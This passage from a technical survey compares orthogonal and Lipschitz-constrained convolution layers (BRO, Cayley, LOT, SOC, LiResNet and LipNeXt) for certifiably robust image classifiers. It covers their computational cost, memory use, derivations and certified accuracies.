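Several layers together can express more orthogonal maps than one, since two reflections in a row make a rotation. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that one BRO layer cannot express every orthogonal map, and argue from experiments that deep networks make up for this. Their evidence is good at the sizes they tried. They compared SOC, LOT and BRO in LipConvNets, a family of plain convolutional networks common in this literature. With ten layers, an initial width of 64 channels and $n=c/8$, certified accuracy on CIFAR-100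 at radius 36/255 was 36.7% for BRO, 36.1% for LOT and 35.5% for SOC.

They also varied the rank in a network with six convolutional layers of 512 channels. Raising it from $n=c/8$ to $3c/4$ more than doubled the time per epoch on CIFAR-100, from 1.57 to 3.75 minutes. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was 40.2% at the lowest rank and 39.8% at the highest. Ordinary accuracy was highest at $n=c/2$, 1.3 points above its value at $c/8$.

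### Measured time and memory

By the operation counts, Cayley and BRO should be faster than a standard convolution. Even when each complex MAC is counted as four real ones, and with symmetry taken into account, Cayley takes about $0.44C$ in the early layer and $1.1C$ in the late one. The measured speeds are very different from what these counts predict. The next table gives the number of epochs each layer completed in two hours of training on CIFAR data, as reported in the *Technical Appendix*, with BCOP for comparison.

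| Network | BCOP | Cayley | LOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small | 127 | 356 | 222 |
| Small | 125 | 214 | 68 |
| Medium | 94 | 70 | 11 |
| Large | 24 | 17 | none reported |

In the medium network, CPL completed 522 epochs, over seven times as many as Cayley, although CPL performs two full convolutions per layer. Much of the difference probably comes from hardware and software. GPU makers have tuned real-valued convolutions for years, whereas matrix inversion requires long chains of dependent steps, and a Fourier transform spends most of its time moving data rather than calculating.

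The counts better predict how the time grows. Doubling the channels multiplies $s^2c^3$ by 8. For LOT, an epoch took 3.3 times as long in the small network as in the extra-small one, and 6.2 times as long in the medium network as in the small one, so the work on the weights clearly came to take up most of the time. The large network has no LOT result, possibly for lack of memory. The intermediate matrices of its twenty 3 × 3 layers would take 107 GB if stored as ordinary complex numbers, and the GPU had 80 GB.

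Cayley started out almost three times as fast as BCOP but was slower in the medium network. Trockman and Kolter, however, reported that Cayley's advantage over BCOP grew as they widened their network. Both results can be right, because Trockman and Kolter's Cayley network also used the Cayley transform for its dense layers, while their BCOP network used the Björck–Bowie iteration there. Their comparison may therefore reflect the dense layers as much as the convolutions. Across architectures, they found that Cayley took between half and four times as long as BCOP.

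That benchmark predates BRO, but Lai and colleagues timed BRO against LOT and SOC in ten-layer LipConvNets on CIFAR-100. The table shows each layer's time as a multiple of BRO's.

| Channels in first layer | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, training | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| SOC, training | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| LOT, inference | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| SOC, inference | 5.9 | 7.9 | 7.8 |

BRO was much faster than LOT throughout. It trained slightly faster than SOC at smaller widths but slower at 64 channels. This fits the formulas, in which BRO's weight-side work grows with $c^3$ and SOC's main computation only with $c^2$. The network also contains five downsampling layers, which are BRO's least efficient case. When the numbers of input and output channels differ, BRO builds a square matrix of the larger size and discards the surplus, whereas Cayley inverts one of the smaller size.

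The three frequency-domain layers differ more in memory use. On Tiny-ImageNet (64 × 64 images), LOT ran out of memory at 48 and 64 channels on 48 GB GPUs, while BRO and SOC trained at all widths. Lai and colleagues also tested each of the three in a network designed for 12 convolutional layers of 512 channels. All 12 layers fit in memory with BRO, but only six with Cayley and two with LOT. By the published formulas, Cayley should need less memory than BRO, so the formulas evidently do not predict memory use well here.

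Having to drop layers may have lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with extra synthetic training images, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 78.3% for BRO, 77.7% for Cayley and 76.4% for LOT. BRO had twice as many layers as Cayley but led it by only 0.6 percentage points, which suggests that depth added little accuracy in this network. Lai and colleagues also used BRO in their own network, BRONet, which they trained on ImageNet.

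### What remains at inference

In all three layers, caching removes the inverses and the Newton steps. Xu and colleagues run LOT's final iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, because it can be unstable at 32 bits, and then store the result at 32 bits. The Fourier transforms remain because MaxMin compares channel values at each pixel, so the network must convert the signal back to pixels after every layer and transform it again for the next one.

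Caching still makes these layers clearly faster than SOC, which repeats its series of convolutions for every input. In Xu and colleagues' tests on networks of 5 to 40 layers, LOT took between 38% and 62% as long as SOC to evaluate. Their abstract gives the figure as a third, slightly better than the best result in their table. BRO was faster than LOT in Lai and colleagues' timings, although both layers do nearly the same work once their matrices are cached. Skipping the mirror-image frequencies could explain a factor of two. The rest may be the time LOT needs to fill the cache, if the measurement included it.

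The cache is larger than an ordinary kernel. According to the *Technical Appendix*, Cayley stores about $s^2c^2/2$ values and LOT $s^2c^2$. For the early layer, this is 2.1 and 4.2 million values, compared with 0.15 million kernel weights. Each complex value takes twice the space of a real one, so Cayley's cached weights take 28 times as much memory as a standard kernel in the early layer and 1.8 times as much in the late layer. BRO could store less by keeping only $n$ orthonormal columns per frequency, in a matrix $U$ with $UU^*=\Pi$, and computing $x-2U(U^*x)$. With $n=c/8$, this would take an eighth of the memory and a quarter of the multiplications of the full matrix.

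The cached matrices also work for only one image size. A BCOP kernel can slide over an image of any size, but matrices for 16 × 16 frequencies do not fit a 20 × 20 image. For a new size, the layer has to pad its small free kernel again and orthogonalise the new matrices. The result is still orthogonal, but it differs slightly from the trained layer.

### Sandwich and LDLT

Two related designs constrain weights and activation together, as CPL and SLL do. The Sandwich layer places a ReLU between two weight matrices and obtains both from a single Cayley transform for rectangular matrices. In its convolutional form, the weights are applied in the frequency domain but the ReLU in the pixel domain, so each layer needs two Fourier transforms and two inverse ones. It also has about twice as many parameters as other layers of the same width. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues,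 2025) bounds a block of several layers at once by splitting one large matrix condition into a smaller condition per layer. This requires matrix square roots, for which the paper replaces the usual eigenvalue computation, at about $\tfrac83m^3$ operations for an $m\times m$ matrix, with a Cholesky factorisation at $\tfrac13m^3$, an eightfold reduction. The paper only outlines the extension to convolutions, which would again apply the method at each frequency. In its experiments on 121 small tabular datasets, Sandwich had the highest average certified accuracy at radius 72/255, with 55.9% against 52.9% for the better LDLT variant. These results are weak evidence about performance on images, where vanishing gradients kept Sandwich out of Prach and colleagues' benchmark.

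## Applying an exponential series to the input: SOC

The Cayley layer builds orthogonal matrices from skew-symmetric ones, which satisfy $A^\top=-A$, but it has to invert a matrix for every frequency. The matrix exponential also turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one, and it takes only multiplications and additions. SOC (Skew Orthogonal Convolution) can therefore work in the pixel domain and apply the exponential to the input as a series of ordinary convolutions. Very little of this computation depends on the weights alone, so caching saves almost no work.

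### From a skew-symmetric matrix to a rotation

The exponential of a matrix is the series

$$\exp(A)=I+A+\frac{A^2}{2!}+\frac{A^3}{3!}+\cdots$$

Transposing every term replaces $A$ by $-A$, so $\exp(A)^\top=\exp(-A)$. This is the inverse of $\exp(A)$, just as $e^{-a}$ is the inverse of $e^a$, so $\exp(A)$ is orthogonal.

In two dimensions the result is a rotation:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-\theta\\\theta&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\exp(A)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

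Since $A^2=-\theta^2I$, the even terms form the cosine series and the odd terms form the sine series. For $\theta=1$, or about 57 degrees, the first column of $e^A$ is $(0.5403, 0.8415)$. Stopping the series after $A^5/5!$ gives $(0.5417, 0.8417)$, which has length 1.0009 instead of 1.

Applying the exponential to a vector $x$ does not require computing the matrix $\exp(A)$. The series has terms $x$, $Ax$, $A(Ax)/2$ and so on, and each term after the first is the previous one multiplied by $A$ and divided by the next whole number.

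### Repeated convolutions of the input

Hoogeboom, Tomczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Convolution Exponential and Generalized Sylvester Flows*, used the exponential series to compute the exponential of a convolution. They were building normalizing flows, generative models made of invertible layers, and the exponential of any matrix is invertible. To avoid storing the convolution's full matrix, they convolved the input with the same kernel repeatedly and added up the results.

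For the layer to be orthogonal as well, the full matrix must be skew-symmetric. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (Singla and Feizi) shows how to ensure this. Flipping a kernel in both directions and swapping its input and output channels transposes the full matrix, so SOC subtracts the flipped and swapped copy of a free kernel $M$ from $M$ itself. With one channel, the one-dimensional kernel $(a,b,c)$ becomes $(a-c,\,0,\,c-a)$. Every skew-symmetric convolution with an odd kernel size can be built this way. About half of the weights are redundant after the subtraction, since each entry of the new kernel is the negative of another.

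With $L$ for the skew-symmetric kernel and $\star$ for convolution, the layer computes

$$x+L\star x+\frac{L\star(L\star x)}{2!}+\frac{L\star(L\star(L\star x))}{3!}+\cdots$$

The series needs few terms only if $L$ has a small norm. SOC bounds the norm by reshaping the kernel into a matrix in four ways. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the norm of the convolution is at most 3 times the smallest of the four matrix norms. SOC divides the kernel by that smallest norm and multiplies the result by 0.7, so the convolution's norm is at most 2.1. In trained networks, Singla and Feizi found norms of up to about 1.8.

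A loose bound on the norm of $L$ does less harm here than in CPL or AOL, because the exponential is orthogonal whatever the norm is. The norm only limits how far the layer can rotate its input, and a limit of 2.1 radians still allows a rotation of about 120 degrees.

### Five convolutions in training, eleven at inference

Singla and Feizi use 6 terms in training and 12 in evaluation, where the truncated series has to be very close to orthogonal. They count the input itself as a term, so the layer performs 5 convolutions in training and 11 in evaluation. Prach and colleagues don't count the input, so they report 5 terms in training. The weight-side figures below assume one round of power iteration for each of the four reshaped matrices.

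| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input-side MACs, training | $5C$ | $5C$ |
| Weight-side MACs, training | 0.01% of $C$ | 0.2% of $C$ |
| Memory, formula | $5M+P$ | $5M+P$ |
| Memory, million values | 42.1 | 12.8 |
| MACs at inference | $11C$ | $11C$ |

The ratio of a SOC layer's computation to a standard convolution's is more than twice as high in deployment as in training. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that SOC is slower to evaluate than BCOP.

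A larger batch also barely reduces SOC's computation per example, because it spreads only the weight-side work over more examples, and that work is already negligible. It increases memory use, since all five sets of activations grow with the batch.

For the same reason, SOC is relatively attractive for small batches. In the late layer, AOL's arithmetic is $C$ for the convolution plus $288C/b$ for its scaling factors. This total equals SOC's $5C$ at a batch size of 72 and exceeds it at smaller batch sizes.

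The measured slowdown in training can be smaller or larger than the factor of 5. Prach and colleagues found SOC only about three times slower to train than a standard convolution, for the same reasons that CPL's second convolution added little time. But when Singla and Feizi put SOC into standard residual networks on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 8 times as long as with ordinary convolutions in ResNet-18 and 15 times as long in ResNet-50.

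This is partly because the exponential requires a square matrix. If the numbers of input and output channels differ, SOC uses the larger number for both and either pads the input with zeros or discards the surplus outputs. A ResNet-50 block reduces its channels to a quarter with a 1 × 1 convolution, applies a 3 × 3 convolution, and then expands the channels again. If SOC replaces all three convolutions, the block takes about 12 times as many MACs.

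SOC's overhead is still larger for strided layers. For a stride of 2, SOC rearranges pixels into channels as BCOP does, so a layer from 128 to 256 channels becomes a convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels. Applying this convolution five times takes 40 times as many MACs as an ordinary strided convolution.

In plain convolutional networks, SOC still trained faster than the original BCOP code. For a 5-layer LipConvNet on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 31 seconds with SOC and 96 seconds with BCOP. For a 40-layer LipConvNet, it took 145 seconds with SOC and 295 seconds with BCOP.

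### Why there is no small kernel to store

A sum of repeated convolutions is itself a linear map, but computing one equivalent kernel after training and storing it is difficult because of the kernel's size.

Take the one-dimensional skew-symmetric kernel $(-0.5,\,0,\,0.5)$. Its exponential is a kernel with infinitely many entries, of which the middle seven are

$$(-0.020,\;0.115,\;-0.440,\;0.765,\;0.440,\;0.115,\;0.020).$$

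Truncating the series gives a finite kernel that grows with every term, as *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* also notes in its comparison of methods. The kernel's entries shrink quickly, but cutting it back to size three would destroy its orthogonality.

In two dimensions, each further 3 × 3 convolution adds 2 to the width and height of the equivalent kernel. Five convolutions correspond to an 11 × 11 kernel, and eleven correspond to a 23 × 23 kernel. Applying the 3 × 3 convolution eleven times takes $11C$, much less than the $59C$ for a single 23 × 23 convolution.

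A network can still cache the exponential of a 1 × 1 kernel as an ordinary matrix, because the kernel does not grow. On very small images, it can also store the exponential's full matrix. In the late layer, this matrix has 8,192 rows and 67 million entries. Multiplying by it takes $1.8C$ instead of $11C$, but storing it takes 28 times the memory of the kernel. In the early layer, multiplying by the full matrix would take $28C$.

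Zero padding is another obstacle. SOC pads the image with zeros before every convolution, which discards whatever the previous convolution moved past the border, so no single kernel gives the same result near the border. This is how SOC can be orthogonal with zero padding, even though Li and colleagues proved that a one-dimensional kernel orthogonal with zero padding can have only one entry. Boissin and colleagues write that SOC's proofs assume circular padding and that the effect of zero padding is hard to determine. But Singla and Feizi's proof that flipping the kernel transposes the full matrix explicitly uses zero padding, so this objection does not seem to apply to the original layer.

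### One weight gradient instead of five

*Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) reduced SOC's training time by approximating its gradient. For each convolution, the backward pass computes one gradient for the input and another for the kernel, and each takes about as many MACs as the forward convolution. Five convolutions thus take $15C$ per training step. Because all five use the same kernel, the exact method computes five kernel gradients and adds them up. The approximation computes only one, which reduces the total to $11C$, a saving of 27%.

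To see where the shortcut comes from, suppose that $A$ changes by a small matrix $E$. Then $\exp(A)$ changes by

$$\sum_{l,m\ge0}\frac{A^l\,E\,A^m}{(l+m+1)!}.$$

Singla and Feizi replace $(l+m+1)!$ by $(l+1)!\,(m+1)!$. The double sum then splits into a product:

$$\Big(\sum_{l\ge0}\frac{A^l}{(l+1)!}\Big)\,E\,\Big(\sum_{m\ge0}\frac{A^m}{(m+1)!}\Big).$$

Write $g$ for the gradient at the layer's output. The approximate gradient for $A$ is $vu^\top-uv^\top$, with

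$$u=\sum_{m\ge0}\frac{A^mx}{(m+1)!},\qquad v=\sum_{l\ge0}\frac{(-A)^l g}{(l+1)!}.$$

Computing $u$ and $v$ takes no extra work if the layer evaluates its series from the inside out, as $x+A\big(x+\tfrac{A}{2}(x+\cdots)\big)$. The outer brackets then contain $u$, and the backward pass produces $v$ in the same way. In a convolutional layer, one ordinary kernel gradient computed from $u$ and $v$ replaces the five. Only $u$ must stay in memory between the forward and backward passes, so in principle the activation memory could also fall from $5M$ to about $M$.

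The two formulas agree whenever $l$ or $m$ is zero. They first differ in the $AEA$ term, where their coefficients differ by $1/12$. The appendix of *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* treats this and all later differences as negligible, which is generous, because $AEA/12$ can be 27% as large as $E$ if $A$ has a norm of 1.8.

The 2 × 2 rotation suggests why training works despite the error. Its approximate derivative with respect to $\theta$ is exactly $\big(\sin(\theta/2)/(\theta/2)\big)^2$ times the true derivative. This is 8% too small at 1 radian and 24% too small at 1.8, but it always has the right sign, so the optimiser takes a shorter step in the correct direction. In larger matrices, the error varies between components and can change the direction of the step.

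Singla and Feizi tested the method on LipConvNets with 6 to 41 SOC layers, training each for 200 epochs on one consumer GPU. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, with certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

| SOC layers | Seconds per epoch, exact | Seconds per epoch, approximate | Time saved | Certified accuracy, exact | Certified accuracy, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30.6 | 25.3 | 17% | 60.09% | 60.12% |
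| 11 | 48.4 | 37.1 | 23% | 62.82% | 62.42% |
| 21 | 83.2 | 61.6 | 26% | 63.31% | 62.05% |
| 31 | 119.5 | 84.0 | 30% | 59.65% | 58.84% |
| 41 | 156.3 | 106.0 | 32% | 55.74% | 56.15% |

The saving increases with depth because part of each epoch's time does not depend on the number of SOC layers. From the shallowest network to the deepest, each additional layer added 3.6 seconds per epoch with the exact gradient and 2.3 with the approximate one, a saving of 36%. This is more than the 27% from the operation count, so kernel gradients probably take longer than expected from their MACs. Singla and Feizi point out that computing a kernel gradient requires summing a separate product for every patch of the image.

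Their results point to a small loss of accuracy, though they describe the effect as almost nil. Over eight depths on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 was lower with the approximation in 13 of 16 comparisons. The average drop over all 16 was 0.4 percentage points. There are no error bars, so individual differences mean little. For a fixed training time, the approximation still looks worthwhile, since it lets the deepest network complete 47% more epochs.

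The much larger accuracy gains in the same paper come mainly from replacing the last linear layer with a small nonlinear network. Computing the certificate then requires solving an optimisation problem, which takes far more computation than the usual subtraction and division.

### Orthogonium's merged kernel

Boissin and colleagues compute the equivalent kernel in Orthogonium's version of SOC, despite the kernel's size. They use block convolution to merge the terms of the series into one kernel after each weight update, then apply that kernel once per input. The layer therefore stores one set of activations instead of one per term. With the original five terms, this saves 134 megabytes in the early layer and leaves room for larger networks and batches.

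They also replace the bound from the four reshaped matrices with AOL's scaling, which makes the series converge faster, so 3 or 4 terms suffice instead of 6. If the input counts as a term, 4 terms give a 7 × 7 kernel. Applying it takes $5.4C$, compared with $3C$ for three separate convolutions. Boissin and colleagues say the speedup is limited in practice because convolution routines are optimised for small kernels and large images.

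Merging also adds computation on the weights, which SOC otherwise avoids. Composing the 7 × 7 kernel takes about 306 products of $c\times c$ matrices, which is 7% of $C$ in the early layer but more than four times $C$ in the late one. A larger batch reduces this computation's share of the total, and caching the kernel removes it.

The merged version makes most sense for depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, and Boissin and colleagues list these among its main uses. In this case, the $c\times c$ matrices shrink to single numbers. BCOP cannot build such kernels because it needs at least two channels per group. Documentation from DEEL, the research project behind Orthogonium, describes the layer as still in development and in need of further tests to confirm that it is exactly orthogonal.

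## Moving the constraint into the loss or the optimiser: LiResNet and LipNeXt

AOL, BCOP, BRO and SOC build the constraint into the layer, so every training step computes the constraint and differentiates through it. LiResNet (Linear ResNet) and LipNeXt use ordinary weights instead. LiResNet's loss function penalises large spectral norms, and LipNeXt's optimiser moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another. LiResNet brought single-pass certification to ImageNet, and LipNeXt extended it to models with two billion parameters.

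### A residual block that is still one convolution

Residual connections help ordinary networks a lot, but early certified residual networks did worse than plain convolutional ones. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) attributed this to loose bounds on the Lipschitz constants of residual blocks. A standard residual block computes $x+g(x)$, where $g$ is two or three convolutions with activations between them. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K_g$, the simple bound for the block is $1+K_g$. This bound is tight only if the largest change in $g$'s output is in the same direction as the change in its input, which is unlikely in high-dimensional space.

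Suppose $g$ rotates every vector by 90 degrees and halves it. The easy bound on the Lipschitz constant of $x + g(x)$ is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, but $x$ and $g(x)$ are perpendicular, so the true constant is $\sqrt{1+0.25} \approx 1.118$. Over 12 such blocks, the bound grows to 130 while the product of the true constants grows to only 3.8, so the bound gives a certified radius 34 times smaller than that product would.

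A LiResNet block computes $x+\mathrm{Conv}(x)$ and then applies the activation. This sum is itself a convolution, whose kernel is the learned kernel with 1 added at the centre of each channel's connection to itself. Power iteration can therefore estimate the norm of the whole block without bounding the two branches separately.

A plain convolution can represent everything such a block can, so any advantage must come from training, and it turned out to be large. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 for 256-channel networks trained with the same loss.

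| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Standard residual blocks | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

This is more evidence for Prach and colleagues' suggestion that a layer should be able to pass its input through easily. But adding depth soon stopped helping. LiResNet reached 66.9% at both 30 and 36 blocks.

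### A loss that contains the norms

LiResNet builds on GloRo ("globally robust") training, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021. GloRo multiplies the estimated norms of all layers before the last to get a constant $K$. If $w_i$ is the weight vector that the last layer uses for the score of class $i$, the gap between classes $j$ and $i$ can change by at most

$$K_{ji}=\|w_j-w_i\|_2\,K$$

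per unit of distance. This can be tighter than the general factor $\sqrt2$. If the vectors for "cat" and "dog" have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, their difference also has length 1. With $K=1$, a gap of 0.5 then certifies a radius of 0.5 instead of 0.354.

The original GloRo loss looks only at the strongest rival class. With many classes, the strongest rival keeps changing, and progress against one can undo progress against another. Early in training on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, more than 30% of the images had a different strongest rival from one epoch to the next, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues therefore proposed EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), which raises the scores of all rivals at once:

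$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(f_y)}{\sum_i\exp\big(f_i+\tilde\epsilon_iK_{yi}\big)},\qquad \tilde\epsilon_i=\min\Big(\max\Big(\frac{f_y-f_i}{K_{yi}},\,0\Big),\,\epsilon\Big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, $f_i$ is the score of class $i$, and $\epsilon$ is the target radius for training. The term for $y$ gets no addition. The fraction is the radius currently certified against class $i$, so the loss never requires a radius much larger than the network can already certify. Suppose the correct class, "cat", scores 2.1 and "dog" scores 1.6, with $K_{yi}=2$ and $\epsilon=0.28$. The certified radius against "dog" is 0.25, so EMMA adds $0.25\times2=0.5$ to the score for "dog", and the two classes tie.

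The backward pass treats $\tilde\epsilon_i$ as a constant but differentiates through $K_{yi}$, so the optimiser can reduce the loss by widening the gap or reducing the norms. EMMA improved LiResNet's certified accuracy by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 but by more than a point on Tiny-ImageNet.

### What LiResNet adds to a convolution

As in CPL, each round of power iteration adds 0.8% to the layer's $C$ MACs at a batch size of 256, so ten rounds would add less than 8%. Memory stays close to $M+P$ because the layer needs neither a second set of activations nor a chain of intermediate weight matrices.

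After training, the identity and the learned kernel merge into one standard kernel, so a LiResNet block needs $C$ MACs at inference. The norms are the same for every image, so power iteration needs to converge only once. Hu and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in under a minute, whereas studies of randomized smoothing usually test about 500.

Their ImageNet network converts each image to 16 × 16 positions and applies 12 blocks with 588 channels. They trained it for 400 epochs on eight A100 GPUs, and it reached 35.0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. They chose GloRo over orthogonal layers partly because Cayley, BCOP and SOC did not easily fit into memory at this image size.

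### Cholesky orthogonalisation for the dense layers

LiResNet still underfitted its training data, and adding more blocks helped little. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) added eight dense layers of width 2,048 near the end of the network. Because these layers act once per image instead of at 256 positions, together they take only 34 million MACs per image, less than half a percent of what the 12 convolutional blocks take.

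Penalising the norm worked less well for dense layers than making them orthogonal. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the length of the singular vectors, because power iteration needs more rounds in high dimensions to give a useful gradient. Length can't be the whole explanation, because regularisation works well for a 512-channel convolution on a 16 × 16 image, whose singular vectors have 131,072 entries. In training, dense layers with a norm penalty started slowly and needed 300 to 600 epochs to overtake SLL and Sandwich layers.

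To orthogonalise a free square matrix $V$, they use the Cholesky factorisation, which writes $VV^\top$ as $LL^\top$ with a lower triangular $L$. The orthogonal matrix is $W=L^{-1}V$, since

$$WW^\top=L^{-1}VV^\top L^{-\top}=L^{-1}LL^\top L^{-\top}=I .$$

The result is the same as in the Gram–Schmidt process, which takes the rows one by one, removes their overlap with earlier rows and scales them to length 1. For the matrix from the AOL example,

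$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}1.414&0\\0.707&0.707\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.707&0.707\\-0.707&0.707\end{pmatrix}.$$

LOT's formula $(VV^\top)^{-1/2}V$ also uses $VV^\top$, but it requires an inverse square root. For the same $V$, it gives the closest orthogonal matrix to $V$, which is a rotation by 27 degrees instead of 45. Training doesn't require the closest orthogonal matrix, so the triangular factor is enough and takes less compute.

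For a $c\times c$ matrix, forming $VV^\top$ takes $c^3$ MACs, the factorisation about $c^3/6$, and solving for $W$ about $c^3/2$. The total is $1.7c^3$, whereas ten Newton steps with three products each take $30c^3$. With Cholesky, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 32.4 seconds on an A100, compared with 37.8 for Cayley and 51.2 for the matrix exponential. All three runs used the same convolutions, so the differences in time come only from the dense layers. Certified accuracy was 78.1% for both Cholesky and the exponential, 77.2% for Cayley and 77.0% for the norm penalty.

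The convolutions kept the norm penalty because orthogonalising them in the same way would require Fourier transforms of every feature map. In the final network, each dense layer orthogonalises $I+V$ instead of $V$, so it can easily pass its input through, as a LiResNet block can.

Most of the improvement over LiResNet came from other changes. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 8.1 points, from 70.0% to 78.1%. Adding ordinary dense layers contributed 3.4 points, orthogonalising them in the new way contributed 2.2, and better use of generated training images contributed 2.5. On ImageNet, the new network reached 38.3% with two million generated images.

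### One step of LipNeXt's optimiser

A Cholesky layer still computes an orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained one at every step. *LipNeXt* stores the orthogonal matrix itself and updates it with small rotations. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, so an ordinary gradient step leaves the surface because it follows a straight line.

Let $X$ be the current orthogonal matrix and $G$ the gradient of the loss with respect to it. One step goes as follows.

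1. Remove the part of $G$ that would stretch $X$ instead of rotating it. The projected gradient is $G-X\cdot\tfrac12(X^\top G+G^\top X)$.
2. Multiply by $X^\top$. This leaves $A=\tfrac12(X^\top G-G^\top X)$, which is skew-symmetric.
3. Pass $A$ through the running averages of Adam, a standard optimiser, and multiply by the negative learning rate to get the update $\Delta$.
4. Replace $X$ by $X\exp(\Delta)$.

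The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, as in SOC, so the new $X$ is orthogonal. Adam divides each entry by a measure of its recent size. This keeps $\Delta$ skew-symmetric if the averages use $A$, since mirrored entries of $A$ always have the same size. The published pseudocode leaves out step 2, but the update formula in the same paper includes it.

For a small example, take $X=I$, a learning rate of 0.1 and no Adam:

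$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.5\\-0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.3\\-0.3&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.03\\0.03&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new $X$ is a rotation by 0.03 radians. An ordinary gradient step would have given a matrix with columns of length 0.970 and 0.981.

SOC needs at least five convolutions because its exponent can be large. The exponent in LipNeXt is only the update from one training step, so a few terms are enough. LipNeXt chooses the number of terms by the Frobenius norm of $\Delta$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the table, one product is for $X^\top G$, one is for the final multiplication and the rest are for the powers of $\Delta$. The last column gives the largest relative change in a vector's length that the omitted terms can cause.

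| Frobenius norm of $\Delta$ | Highest power used | Matrix products | Largest error in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | $\Delta^2$ | 3 | 0.00002% |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | $\Delta^3$ | 4 | 0.004% |
| 0.25 to 1 | $\Delta^4$ | 5 | 0.08% |
| 1 or more | full exponential | more than 5 | none |

This agrees with the figure of at most five products per update in *LipNeXt*, as long as the last row does not apply, which depends on the learning rate. Adam typically changes each entry by up to the learning rate, and if every entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes by 0.001, the update has a Frobenius norm of 4.1. To keep the norm below 1, the typical entry must change by less than 0.00024. *LipNeXt* argues that larger models need smaller learning rates anyway, so this condition is plausible, but it gets harder to meet as the matrices grow.

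The errors also accumulate. An ImageNet epoch with batches of 1,024 has 1,251 steps, and an error of 0.004% in the same direction at each step would add up to 5%. LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition $X=U\Sigma V^\top$ of each matrix once per epoch and replaces $X$ by $UV^\top$, the closest orthogonal matrix, which sets all singular values back to 1. LOT's formula gives the same matrix, but LOT computes it for every frequency at every step. Even if a decomposition took as long as 100 matrix products, LipNeXt's use of it once per epoch would add less than a tenth of a product per step.

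LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a method that regularly moves the weights halfway back to where they were some steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal, so LipNeXt adds up the updates $\Delta$ since the last such move, halves the sum, and multiplies the matrix from that point by the exponential of the result. On CIFAR-10, removing the decomposition lowered certified accuracy from 73.2% to 72.3%, and removing Lookahead lowered it to 72.4%.

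### Shifts instead of kernels

The optimiser works for matrices but not for convolution kernels. Brau and colleagues know of no update rule that acts directly on a kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. After its first layer, LipNeXt avoids the problem by shifting some channels by one pixel instead of using learned kernels.

With the standard settings, one-sixteenth of the channels shift in each direction (up, down, left and right), and the other three-quarters stay in place. Like BCOP's circular shifts, these shifts preserve the norm. They involve no multiplications, but the GPU still has to copy the data.

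*LipNeXt* justifies the shifts with a theorem. A convolution with one channel, stride 1 and circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

Suppose a one-dimensional kernel has more than one non-zero entry, and let $a$ and $z$ be the first and last, $p$ positions apart. If a copy of the kernel is shifted by $p$, its non-zero entries overlap the original's only where $a$ meets $z$, so the inner product of the two is $az$. Orthogonality requires this product to be 0, but $a$ and $z$ are both non-zero. The kernel must therefore have only one non-zero entry, with absolute value 1. The same argument works in two dimensions if the positions are ordered row by row.

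The image must be large enough that the copies don't overlap a second time by wrapping around the edge. The published theorem omits this condition and is false without it. For example, the kernel $(0.3, 0.9, -0.3, 0.1)$ on a ring of four positions is orthogonal but has four non-zero entries. The proof fails because it uses the equality case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality without showing that equality holds. The error doesn't affect LipNeXt's guarantee, because shifts preserve distances whether or not the theorem is true.

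Always shifting the same channels would restrict the network, so each block first mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix $R$, then applies the shift $\mathcal S$, and then undoes the mixing. A second orthogonal matrix $Q$ and an activation $\sigma$ follow:

$$x\;\mapsto\;\sigma\big(Q\,R^\top\mathcal S(R(x+p))+b\big).$$

The map $R^\top\mathcal SR$ is closely related to BCOP. It is an orthogonal convolution with a plus-shaped kernel of five entries. Each entry is a projector, like the two entries of BCOP's $[N, I-N]$. LipNeXt is "convolution-free" in that it never builds this kernel.

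The term $p$ is a learned number for each position in the image, which lets the network distinguish positions. Adding it does not change distances. With $p$, circular shifts reached 73.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and shifts that fill in zeros reached 72.6%. Without $p$, the zero-filled shifts did better, probably because zeros at the border also reveal the position. The shifts matter far more. Accuracy fell to 53.6% without them and was 67.4% when all channels were shifted.

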